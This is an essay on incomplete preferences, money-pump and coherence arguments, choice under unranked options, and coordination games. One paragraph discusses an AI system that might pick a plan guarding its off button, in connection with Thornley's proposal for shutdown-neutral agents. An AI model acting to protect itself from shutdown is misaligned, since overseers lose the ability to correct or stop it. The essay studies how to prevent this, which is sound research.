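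Actualists and possibilists would both advise an ideal agent to agree to write the comments, because it has unlimited willpower and would write them. Willpower doesn't settle the toxin puzzle, though, because an agent that refuses to drink doesn't lack willpower if it thinks refusing is best.

### Whether an intention can give an ideal agent a new reason

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Michael Bratman (2009) describes a role for intentions that doesn't depend on anyone paying you to form them. People settle on partial plans and fill them in later. Once you have decided to go to Rome by train, you can stop thinking about flights and look for a hotel near the station. If your reasons favoured neither the train nor the plane, your intention settles the matter, and you can build other plans on it.

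The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the value of keeping to a plan with John Broome's discussion of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that, for Abraham, obeying God and saving Isaac are unranked. He could then set out for the mountain and turn back when he gets there. Like the agent that exchanged one career for another and back again, he would end up worse off than he started, because the journey would have damaged the trust between father and son. He can avoid this by deciding what to do and keeping to it.

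In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Bratman explains why it makes sense to keep to an intention. People have limited cognitive resources, so they usually do better not to reconsider. When they do reconsider, they should start with a presumption in favour of what they had decided. But Bratman denies that the earlier decision is a further reason for the act. He thinks people who now prefer something else should normally do that instead, and he calls sticking to the earlier decision anyway "policy worship".

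Bratman makes an exception for some temptations. Suppose you have a policy of drinking one glass of wine at dinner so that you can work afterwards. When someone offers you a second glass, you prefer to drink it just this once. Bratman thinks it can be rational to refuse if you would later regret drinking it and be glad to have refused. The toxin is different, because once you had the money you wouldn't be glad to have drunk it. More recently, he has suggested that in such temptations you may be under rational pressure to change your present preference rather than to act against it.

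The appeal to regret depends on people identifying with how they will see things later. Bratman says that people who plan normally do, but someone who didn't would have no obvious reason to put tomorrow's opinion above tonight's. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resisting temptation requires a plan. If you are browsing the web when you should be writing a memo, no single extra second will stop you from finishing it, but enough of them will. You have to stop in time, but you needn't choose the moment in advance. Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, argues more generally that theories of rationality should give intentions a much smaller role.

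An ideal agent can reconsider its plans without spending time or effort, so it doesn't need Bratman's first reason for keeping to them. Its intentions can still change the facts. If it has paid for a hotel in Rome or told a friend to meet it there, changing its mind would waste the money or let the friend down, and its utility function already covers those consequences. Without such effects, it is hard to see how an intention could give the agent a new reason. If an intention alone could do so, an agent could justify a bad act just by intending it beforehand.

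Abraham can avoid turning back without a new reason. He could remember that he had the chance to stay at home, and refuse to end up with anything worse than that, much as Williams's Alpha could keep track of his past actions. That rule would settle what he does at the mountain, but not whether he sets out. One ideal Abraham could stay at home while another with the same preferences set out and sacrificed Isaac, and neither would depart from his plan.

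## The money pump, and whether avoiding loss makes an agent a utility maximiser

Abraham could avoid a pointless journey by refusing to end up with anything worse than staying at home. Many writers on rationality think avoiding losses takes much more. They hold that an agent that would never, in any situation, pay for something it could have kept for free must satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and so must be an expected utility maximiser. If they are right, unranked options are a defect that an ideal agent wouldn't have.

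### The dean's three contracts

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a new professor with three possible contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title costs only $500 each time. But the professor prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more.

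The professor starts with contract A. The dean charges $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has A again but is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the swaps. Philosophers call someone in this position a *money pump*.

A professor who knew about all three swaps in advance could avoid this by reasoning backwards. The last swap would be tempting, so accepting the second would lead to holding A with $60 less. The professor would rather keep C, so would stop after the first swap, having paid $20 for a contract better than A.

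But the dean can use this foresight against the professor. Suppose the dean first asks for $20 to go away. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer B in exchange for A, and if the professor refuses that too, C in exchange for A. The professor would accept the last offer, since C is better than A. So the second offer is a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. The first offer is therefore a choice between paying $20 to keep A and ending up with B. If the professor prefers A to B by more than $20, the professor pays, although refusing every offer would have kept A for free.

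Earlier pumps that worked against agents with foresight were weaker because they assumed that an agent would still trust itself to choose rationally after choosing irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this assumption by using problems like the dean's second scheme, in which the agent's reasoning leads to a choice that ends the game.

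### Swapping a law job for a clarinet and back

The pump for unranked options needs only two swaps. Suppose you have the law job from the earlier example and have no preference between it and a career as a clarinettist, even if you take £100 off either one. You accept an offer to swap the law job for the clarinet career, then another to swap back to the law job minus £100. You had no preference between the options in either swap, but you have lost £100. If you had valued the two careers exactly equally, you would have refused the second swap.

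However, nothing in your preferences makes you accept the second swap. You might keep the clarinet, in which case you have lost nothing and the other person has gained nothing. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit anyone. To build a pump that an agent can't escape, he first argues that even the first swap is irrational:

1. Making both swaps is irrational, because you knowingly end up with less than you could have kept for free.
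2. If a series of choices is irrational, and your beliefs and preferences aren't, at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. The second swap isn't irrational. By then you can only have the clarinet or the law job minus £100, and you prefer neither. The original law job is a sunk cost.
4. So if you make both swaps, the first one is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what you will actually do later. So the first swap is irrational even if you go on to keep the clarinet.

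The resulting rule of caution is that an agent shouldn't give something up for a later choice in which it could permissibly pick something worse but couldn't get anything it prefers to what it gave up.

Now suppose that someone makes you four offers in order, and accepting any of them ends the series.

| Offer | What you get if you accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | the law job minus £100 |
| 2 | the law job minus £200 |
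| 3 | the clarinet |
| 4 | the clarinet minus £100 |

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps the law job and pays nothing. A cautious agent works backwards from offer 4, which it may accept or refuse, because the law job and the clarinet minus £100 are unranked. Accepting offer 3 gives it the clarinet, while refusing could lead to the clarinet minus £100, which is worse, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the clarinet. So it would accept offer 3. That makes offer 2 a choice between the law job minus £200 and the clarinet, which are also unranked, so it might pick either. Accepting offer 1 gives it the law job minus £100, while refusing could lead to the law job minus £200 and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the law job minus £100. So it accepts offer 1 and pays £100 for a job it already had.

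Another premise of the argument is that if a gap in your preferences between two options remains when one is made slightly worse, it also remains when the other is made slightly worse instead. A further premise is that preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. Gustafsson's reason for this further premise is that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on which situations you happen to face.

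Gustafsson argues that an agent can have complete preferences even though nobody could rank every pair of options. The agent needs only a way to rank any two options when it compares them, just as a calculator uses a method for adding numbers instead of storing the sum of every pair.

### Refusing anything worse than what you turned down

Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, thinks an agent can keep its gaps and still avoid these losses. It only needs a policy like Abraham's of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. If it has swapped the law job for the clarinet, it refuses the law job minus £100. In the series of four offers, it won't pay £200 if it has refused to pay £100 to keep the law job, and it won't pay £100 for the clarinet if it has refused it for free. It can end up with either career without paying anything.

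Thornley also shows that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows what offers are coming, can reason backwards, and has transitive preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B, which is worse than A, and C. The policy rules out B, so the agent has to choose C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, by transitivity, and the agent would have seen in advance that turning down A could lead only to something worse, so it wouldn't have turned A down.

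This distinguishes the policy from resolute choice, which can require an agent to do something it no longer wants to do. It also weakens the objection that the original law job is a sunk cost. An agent that has the clarinet and can swap it for the law job minus £100 may choose either. It can keep the clarinet because of its history, as the shopper picked the tin that the light fell on, without claiming that this history gives it a further reason to do so.

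The fifth step of Gustafsson's argument then looks doubtful. His rule of caution forbids swapping the law job for the clarinet even if you are certain you won't swap back at a loss. He admits this seems puzzling, but replies that his argument doesn't depend on how certain you are. Still, an agent that knows it will follow Thornley's policy has nothing to be cautious about. It would pay the £100 only because it obeyed Gustafsson's rule, so the pump is weak evidence against its preferences.

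In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen turned the policy into a formal rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. Roughly, an agent sets aside any plan still open to it that is worse than another, then picks any remaining plan that wasn't worse than one it could have followed earlier. Petersen proved that an agent using this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

The proofs cover both naive and sophisticated agents. For naive agents facing uncertainty, the result requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The result for sophisticated agents doesn't need that restriction, but it does need the condition about earlier plans, because Petersen shows that these agents can lose out without it. The proofs don't require fully transitive preferences, only that an agent's preferences never form a cycle that includes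 a strict preference.

### Whether the policy fills the gaps

An agent that always follows this policy may start to look as if it had no gaps in its preferences. Suppose, as before, that it cares about money and freedom and accepts any weight on money from 0.4 to 0.6. It knows that it will get two offers. The first would take away 2.5 points of money and add 3 points of freedom. The second would add 3 points of money and take away 2.5 points of freedom. The table gives the change in utility for each plan.

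| Weight on money | Neither offer | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Each offer alone is unranked against doing nothing, so an agent that considered them separately could refuse both. But accepting both is better than refusing both at every weight, because it gains half a point of money and half a point of freedom. If an agent following the policy refuses the first offer, it must accept the second. Each of the three plans it may follow is the best plan for some single weight, so an observer could take the agent for an ordinary utility maximiser with that weight.

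John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a more general version of this objection in the discussion of Petersen's essay. Wentworth describes an agent with unranked options as a committee of *subagents*, each with complete preferences, that acts only when they all agree. In the table, a subagent with a weight of 0.6 would veto the first offer, and one with a weight of 0.4 would veto the second, but both gain by agreeing to accept the two together. Wentworth expects such bargains to fill the gaps in the agent's preferences. He thinks a single agent with the same gaps would commit itself to acting the same way, though he says he hasn't worked through the mathematics of that step. In his view, Petersen's rule just fills the gaps at the start, when the agent somehow picks a plan and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan.

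Petersen replies that being able to predict an agent doesn't show what it prefers. A hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water, and it might do so tomorrow. The agent in the table would also have no reason to commit itself to accepting both offers, since it doesn't prefer that plan to accepting only the first.

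The gaps may really shrink when options appear that the agent had never thought of, because its past refusals then limit what it can choose. Petersen proves that they can shrink only so far. If the options can be sorted into groups so that the agent can rank any two in the same group but no two from different groups, it will always have at least as many options to choose between arbitrarily as there are groups. However, the proof leaves out chance events, and options often can't be sorted this way. For example, the law job and the clarinet are unranked, so they must be in different groups. But a third career with 12 points of money and 12 of freedom is better than both, so it would have to be in the same group as each of them.

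Wentworth was thinking about how to build an AI system that lets people shut it down. Thornley has proposed giving such a system no preference about whether its off button is pressed, so that it wouldn't spend resources on influencing this. If the system first picks a plan that includes guarding the button, it doesn't help that another plan was also permissible. Petersen agrees, but says that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements to prevent the system from choosing such a plan.

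Both seem to be right, but about different questions. The policy can make everything an agent does fit a single utility function, but it doesn't determine which one. Two ideal agents with the preferences in the table could accept different offers and end up several points apart on both money and freedom.

### What the theorems prove

The claim that avoiding losses makes an agent a utility maximiser has been especially influential among people who worry about advanced AI. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, defends it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He describes a large family of "coherence theorems", which show that if an agent isn't defeating its own purposes in a particular way, we can view it as consistent in a corresponding way.

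In one of his examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges explains her trades, because she gave 4 apples for each orange and then traded two oranges away for only 2 and 3 apples.

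Another example is Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend, who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he succeeds, he will act as if he had put a consistent price on a life. He might take every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and reject every option that costs more. If he paid $1 million to save one life and refused to pay $100,000 to save three, he could save more lives by moving the money. Yudkowsky allows that the pattern may not be exact, because an option may be too big for the remaining budget, and several prices may fit the same choices. He also says that the theorems don't determine what anyone should value. Someone with circular preferences among three pizza toppings could adopt any of at least six consistent rankings.

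Both examples assume that the agent can already compare its options. Robert has one goal, by which he can rank every way of spending the budget. Alice has exchange rates, and she loses something she cares about by trading at them. An agent that had no exchange rate and refused all three trades would still have its 8 apples and its orange.

Thornley went through the theorems that people usually cite and argued that none of them proves the general claim.

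| Theorem | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | An agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | That breaking an axiom leads to losses |
| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | Similar results that don't start from given probabilities | That breaking an axiom leads to losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Bets can guarantee an agent a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, or if it revises them in the wrong way | Anything about what its preferences must be like |
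| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Anything about preferences or losses |
| Complete class theorem | No policy is at least as good in all circumstances and better in some if and only if the agent's policy maximises expected utility for probabilities that rule no circumstance out | That an agent must have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

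The complete class theorem comes closest, because it connects avoiding worse policies with maximising expected utility. But it applies only to agents that can already rank everything. Gustafsson's book defends each axiom separately, but Thornley points out that its money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Gustafsson says his argument for continuity is only almost a money pump. If the pump for completeness fails, the others don't show that an agent with gaps in its preferences must satisfy the remaining axioms. Adam Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) also rejects the argument from avoiding exploitation.

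Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to Thornley's title by proving a small coherence theorem in the comments. Suppose that for any two possible worlds, there is an amount an agent would pay to move from the first to the second, which is negative if the agent would need to be paid. Suppose also that no round trip costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to move from X to Y, and from Y to Z, it must demand money to move from Z back to X, or the three moves would be a money pump.

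The theorem is correct, but it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every move. Thornley replied that the theorem rules out circular preferences but doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility. The two sides largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether people who talked about coherence theorems had made a mistake or had just left an assumption unstated.

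### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah had earlier objected to the use of these arguments for a different reason. For any agent, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history of the world containing everything the agent ever does, and 0 to every other history. The agent then maximises its utility perfectly, even if all it does is twitch. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises the argument, any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is directed at goals, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply having goals. The comment accepts this reasoning but says it leaves out a connection between the axioms and goals.

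AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that whatever we see an agent do, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others. Even an apparent money pump therefore doesn't prove by itself that an agent lacks a utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of someone who pays an airline to fly them away and bring them home again. They end up where they started with less money, but they wanted the trip. The professor might likewise enjoy swapping contracts.

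Gustafsson blocks this move with a principle like the one Broome proposed for Allais's gambles, which treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires you to be indifferent between them. On this view, having A minus $20 when you could have kept A is no different from having A minus $20. That may well be true, but it is a claim about what people can reasonably care about, and it doesn't follow from the four axioms. Without such a claim, any behaviour fits the description "a perfect utility maximiser".

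Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, shows that the axioms can also easily be made true by definition. Suppose that "preferring" A to B just means expecting more money from A. Such preferences are automatically transitive and satisfy independence. But they no longer have a plausible connection with rational choice, because someone who followed them would never buy insurance for more than its average payout, even though doing so can be rational.

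Wedgwood argues that, on a more natural understanding of preferences, even an ideally rational agent's preferences may break both the *structure axioms*, which require an agent to rank everything in a large domain, and the *coherence axioms*, such as transitivity and independence. For constructivists, the failure of the structure axioms alone means that some rational agents have no unique utility function. This failure is less serious for realists, because desires could have definite strengths even though no theorem derives them from the agent's ranking.

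Wedgwood concludes that rational choices maximise expected goodness rather than expected utility. This would give an agent an aim that doesn't depend on its preferences. But if Raz is right that some careers have no common measure of value, then goodness, like preferences, leaves some options unranked, and maximising it wouldn't help an agent choose between the law job and the clarinet.

### Two boxes and £500

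If an ideal agent may have unranked options, we need to know how it should choose between gambles that involve them. The philosopher Caspar Hare discussed a puzzle about this in 2010, which can be adapted to the two careers. Someone has tossed a coin to decide which career's contract to put in which of two closed boxes, then added £500 to the right-hand box. You may take one box.

| | Heads | Tails |
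|---|---|---|
| Left box | law job | clarinet |
| Right box | clarinet and £500 | law job and £500 |

Each box gives you an even chance of each career, and the right one also gives you £500, so it seems obvious that you should take the right box. But if the coin landed heads, the clarinet with £500 isn't better for you than the law job, and if it landed tails, the law job with £500 isn't better for you than the clarinet, since £500 is too little to settle the choice between them. So you know that if you opened both boxes, you wouldn't prefer what was in the right one, and it's unclear why you must prefer it now.

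The right box scores higher in the model with a range of weights. If £500 is worth half a point of money, the left box averages 7 points at every weight, and the right box averages between 7.2 and 7.3.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, also favour the right box. They argue that you can't always adopt now the attitude you know you would have with full information. Suppose a coin decides which of two otherwise identical boxes contains £500. With full information, you wouldn't be indifferent between the boxes, but you should be indifferent now. Someone who prefers neither box in Hare's case therefore has to explain why "not preferring" is an attitude you can adopt in this way.

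Their own argument uses a third outcome that is worse than both careers in every way, such as having no job. It involves four gambles over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | law job | clarinet | no job |
| Gamble 2 | no job | clarinet | law job |
| Gamble 3 | clarinet | no job | law job |
| Gamble 4 | clarinet | law job | no job |

Going from each gamble to the next swaps "no job" with one of the careers and leaves one state unchanged. Any career is better than no job, so each swap involves only outcomes you can rank. You should therefore be indifferent to which state brings the career and which brings unemployment, as you would be with a bet on a fair coin. So gambles 1 and 2 are equally good, as are 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. By transitivity, 1 and 4 are equally good too. They differ only in swapping the law job and the clarinet between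 the first two states. If you can ignore the third state because it is the same in both, you should also be indifferent to which side of a coin brings which career.

So swapping the contracts in the left box, so that it gives the clarinet on heads and the law job on tails, would make it neither better nor worse. The right box is £500 better than this swapped box whichever way the coin landed, so it must also be better than the original left box.

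The argument relies on transitivity and on the principle that you can ignore states in which two gambles have the same result. Savage defended that principle, and the popular choices in Allais's problem violate it. Someone who rejects the principle could still take the left box, but would have to explain what is wrong with caring only about the chances of each outcome.

### Tossing a coin between things you don't prefer

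*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) describes a case that is harder to settle. Someone likes both apples and oranges but has no fixed exchange rate between them. They don't prefer gaining four apples and losing two oranges to keeping what they have, nor do they prefer gaining four oranges and losing two apples. They are then offered a coin toss between the two trades. On average the toss brings them one more apple and one more orange, which they would certainly like. But whichever way the coin lands, they get a trade they didn't prefer to keeping what they had.

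The principle behind this worry, which Lederman calls *Negative Dominance*, is that if you prefer one gamble to another, you must prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. Every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies it, because if no outcome of the first gamble were better than any outcome of the second, the first gamble couldn't be better.

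When some options are unranked, Negative Dominance conflicts with other attractive principles. Lederman first shows that it conflicts with the view that a gamble over amounts of fruit is exactly as good as getting the average amount of each fruit for certain. The main result is that Negative Dominance also conflicts with the independence axiom if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes and meet some natural conditions. Lederman prefers to give up independence, and proves that a theory with Negative Dominance and a weaker form of independence is consistent. That theory can still require you to take the right box in Hare's case. Negative Dominance permits this because you prefer one possible outcome of the right box, the law job with £500, to one possible outcome of the left, the law job without it.

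The agent with a range of weights breaks Negative Dominance because it preferred a coin toss between the law job and the clarinet to the career that scored 6.8 for both money and freedom, even though it preferred neither of them to that career. Francis and Gustafsson defend such preferences with a choice between pay packages. One offers $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. The other is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. If you value money and holidays in proportion to their amounts, you should prefer the first package, because it is better on average in both respects. You can prefer it to the gamble even if you wouldn't prefer it to either of the gamble's two possible outcomes.

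This is convincing for someone who cares about packages only because of the money and holidays they contain. Lederman can still reply that the person will receive one of the packages, not an average of them. The disagreement matters for ideal agents, because two of them could agree about every pair of sure outcomes, including which pairs are unranked, and still disagree about whether to toss the coin.

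### Preferences in language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, and found that a single utility function fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The models had to name one outcome in each pair, so they would have given an answer even for pairs they did not rank. Finding unranked pairs would take a small-improvement test.

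In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested instead whether models notice gaps in preferences that someone else gives them. They used four models that have since been overtaken: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B. Each model answered every type of question 30 times. Some questions had an answer that followed from the stated preferences, and others didn't. For example, if a person prefers a to b and b to c, it follows that they prefer a to c, but nothing follows about how they rank d.

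The models did much worse on the questions without an answer, and in several settings they hardly ever answered that it was unknown. All four almost always favoured the bundle with the highest-ranked item when asked which of two bundles a person would prefer, if the person's ranking of single items didn't settle it. They did this even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20, and they seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption.

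When the models had to work out a ranking from separate comparisons, Claude and Gemini tended to claim preferences that didn't follow from them, while GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often missed preferences that did. Offering "not enough information" as a possible answer helped Gemini recognise when the comparisons didn't settle the question, but it led Claude to choose that answer even when they did.

These results don't show whether the models' own preferences have gaps. But if a model handles its own choices as it handled the bundles, its answers could look perfectly consistent because it was applying a simple rule wherever it had no preference. A model acting for a user could also apply such a rule wherever the user had no preference, without telling the user that their preferences didn't settle the choice.

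## Meeting a stranger in New York when several choices are equally rational

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go if they had to meet someone in New York without agreeing on a place or communicating. In a 2005 interview with Region Focus, a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, he recalled that a large share chose the clock at the information desk in Grand Central Station. The usual time was noon, according to the American Economic Association.

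Many of these people were students. Most students in New England then went to single-sex colleges, so couples often met in New York, and all the trains went to Grand Central. When Schelling later asked other students the question, they almost never answered Grand Central.

Suppose the two people care only about meeting, not about where. Their preferences have no gaps, and each knows what the other wants. But neither can work out from this where to go, because the best place for each to go is wherever the other goes.

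### Why rationality doesn't single out a place

Game theorists analyse such problems by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Both people going to Grand Central is an equilibrium. Both waiting outside the same laundry in Queens is also an equilibrium, since either would miss the other by going elsewhere.

Strategies can also be random. Suppose there are ten possible places and each person picks one with equal probability. Every place then offers a 10% chance of meeting, so neither person can do better by changing strategy. This is also an equilibrium if both pick with equal probability from the same three places, or from any other group of the ten. Each group, including groups of one, gives one equilibrium, so there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 equilibria.

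Assuming that the players are rational doesn't reduce the number of places where they could rationally meet. Economists usually assume that rationality is *common knowledge*, meaning that each player is rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. This rules out acts that no sensible belief could support, but it doesn't rule out going to the laundry. Ann may go there because she expects Bob to, and she may expect this because she thinks he expects her there, and so on. The same reasoning supports Grand Central equally well.

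In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden describes how game theorists have tried to get around the problem of several equally rational choices by imagining an authoritative book that lists, for every game, the one thing rationality requires each player to do. If all players own the book and trust it, its advice must be an equilibrium, or someone would gain by ignoring it. But many different books would pass that test. The advice in one could be for everyone to go to Grand Central, and in another to go to the laundry. Sugden says only faith supports the idea that one of these books has real authority.

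### A game with an obvious answer

It ought to help if one equilibrium is better for everybody. In the game *Hi-Lo*, which David Hodgson discussed in 1967, two players each choose High or Low. The first number in each cell is the utility to the player choosing the row.

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both playing High is an equilibrium. Both playing Low is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched to High alone would get 0 instead of 1. To find the third equilibrium, let p be the probability that the other player chooses High. High then has an expected utility of 2p, and Low has 1 − p. These are equal when p = 1/3, so if each plays High a third of the time, neither gains by changing. They match on High one time in nine, match on Low four times in nine, and otherwise get nothing. Each averages 2/3, which is less than the 1 each would get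 if both played Low.

Most people find Hi-Lo easy and play High. However, the calculation shows only that you should play High if you think there is more than a one in three chance that the other player will. If you try to work out that chance by reasoning as they would, you find that they should play High if they think there is more than a one in three chance that you will.

Sugden illustrates this with two footballers on the same team. One has to pass left or right, and the other has to run left or right to meet the ball. If both choose left, they have a 10% chance of scoring, and if both choose right, 11%. The day before the match, the coach tells them both to choose right. One player objects that right is better for him only if his teammate also chooses it, and that the coach has given his teammate no more reason to choose it than he has given him. Both players want the team to score,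 so the objection isn't selfish.

A player could reason that someone who chose at random would play High half the time. High would then average 1 and Low ½, so High is the better reply. Anyone who expects their partner to reason this way should also play High. Many people may well decide this way, but the reasoning starts by assuming that a player chooses at random, and ideal players have no grounds for assuming that about each other.

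Or a player could reason that two ideal agents in the same position will do the same thing, so the only possible results are that both get 2 or both get 1. This treats one player's choice as evidence about the other's, as evidential decision theory does in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist would reply that one player's choice has no effect on the other's. Even if the argument works for Hi-Lo, it can't help the two people in New York, because meeting at the laundry is just as good for them as meeting at Grand Central.

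In 1975 David Gauthier proposed adding to the usual theory the principle that if one equilibrium is at least as good for every player as any other, and better for someone, all players should do their part in it. He thought this was in the spirit of maximising utility. Sugden objects that the principle is advice to the players as a group, while the usual theory is about what each player should do given what they expect of the others.

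### Hunting a stag or a hare

Gauthier's principle is less obviously right when the better equilibrium is risky. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses these payoffs:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

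It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt the stag, and also for both to hunt hares. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988) called the first equilibrium *payoff-dominant*, because both players do better in it. The second is *risk-dominant*, which in a symmetric game like this means that hunting hares is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt the stag or hares. If p is the probability that the other player hunts the stag, then hunting the stag has an expected utility of 4p, and hunting hares has an expected utility of 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Hunting the stag is therefore better only if p is above 2/3. When p is 1/2, hunting the stag has an expected utility of 2 and hunting hares has 2.5.

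In Hi-Lo, High is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, but in the stag hunt the two criteria favour different equilibria. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, though Harsanyi later developed a theory based on risk dominance. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cites work by Kandori and colleagues on how persistent small shocks can lead a population that keeps adjusting its behaviour to the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run. This helps predict what a population will end up doing, but it doesn't apply to two hunters who meet only once.

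Talking beforehand might not help either, as Robert Aumann pointed out. A hunter who plans to hunt hares gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 2 if the other hunts hares too. So each hunter has a reason to promise to hunt the stag whatever they intend to do, and the promise is poor evidence of what they will do.

Two ideal hunters could therefore have these same utilities and still act differently, because one follows payoff dominance and the other risk dominance. If they are paired, the first gets 0 and the second gets 3.

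### Whether salience gives ideal players a reason

Schelling called a solution like Grand Central a *focal point*. It stands out in a way that can help people coordinate. This kind of salience is different from the kind that directs an agent's attention. An ideal agent could consider every address in New York and still notice that Grand Central stands out.

Schelling thought that each rational player should look for a clue that the other is likely to find too, and then use it without asking whether the clue is rational. In his words, they need "an excuse, if not a reason" for treating one equilibrium as special. A theory that forbade this would leave them choosing at random, and they would do worse than ordinary people. He argued that people who follow a theory of how to choose should do at least as well as people without one.

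Gilbert (1989) denies in *Rationality and Salience* that salience by itself gives ideal players a reason to choose the salient option. She imagines a kidnapper who puts two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells. Each has a red, a blue, a yellow and a purple button. If they press the same colour, they both go free, and otherwise they both die. Before they choose, they hear on the radio that the president is having a birthday party with red tablecloths, red clothes and red food. Red now stands out, and this is common knowledge between them.

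Sally knows that she should press red if Joe will. To work out whether he will, she imagines his reasoning, but he should press red if she will. She can go on like this forever without finding a reason for either of them to press red. The radio has given them something to notice, but it hasn't changed the payoffs or told either of them what the other will do.

Jane Heal argued that both players have a good reason to choose the salient option, red, because it is the only way, or the most reliable way, to coordinate. Gilbert replies that they would coordinate equally well if both pressed blue. Red could be more reliable only because people tend to choose what stands out, and Heal had said the players didn't need to know about any such tendency. Gilbert also imagines a different broadcast, which reports that Sally and Joe are both terrified of red and would do anything to avoid it. This would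 make red stand out even more, but pressing it would be foolish.

The philosopher David Lewis had relied on such a tendency in his account of conventions. He thought people may choose the salient option as a last resort, when they have no stronger reason to choose anything. If Sally thinks Joe will do this, then on the usual theory she has a reason to press red, even if she is wrong about him. They could both press red for good reasons while each wrongly believed that the other was acting on impulse. Gilbert agrees with Lewis that salience gives someone a reason to choose an option only when combined with a belief like this. She thinks people probably feel an unreasoned pull towards what stands out, see no reason to resist it, and then mistake the pull for a requirement of reason.

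Gauthier tried to do without the tendency. In his example, set in 1910, two people have agreed to meet off the train from Leicester that reaches London at 12:05. Too late, they realise that there are two such trains, a Midland train to St Pancras and a Great Central train to Marylebone. They don't care which one they use, but both know that the Midland carries more passengers. Meeting is worth 5 to each of them. Gauthier suggests that they treat the choice as one between seeking the salient option and ignoring salience by picking a station at random, rather than as one between two stations.

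If both seek the salient option, they are certain to meet. If either picks at random, they have only an even chance of meeting, which is worth 2.5 to each. So seeking salience is now never worse than ignoring it, and is better if the other person seeks it too. But Gilbert points out that the original difficulty returns, because you have a reason to think about the choice this way only if the other person will, and they are in the same position. The new description also leaves out the option of deliberately going to Marylebone. An ideal agent can't rule out that the other person will go there just by describing the choice differently, and if they do, seeking salience is worth 0.

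I think Gilbert is right about ideal strangers who know nothing about each other except that they are rational. But Sally would need very little evidence to settle her choice. If she thinks there is a 28% chance that Joe will press red and a 24% chance for each of the other colours, she should press red. Anyone who has met people has that much evidence. But she can't work out from her utility function or Joe's which colour he is slightly more likely to press.

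### Circles, triangles and teams

Michael Bacharach's theory of *variable frames* starts from how players describe their options to themselves. Suppose two people look at the same picture of nine triangles and a circle, and each must mark one object. They win if they mark the same one. If they see nothing to distinguish one triangle from another, each can decide to do only three things.

| What both players do | Chance of a match |
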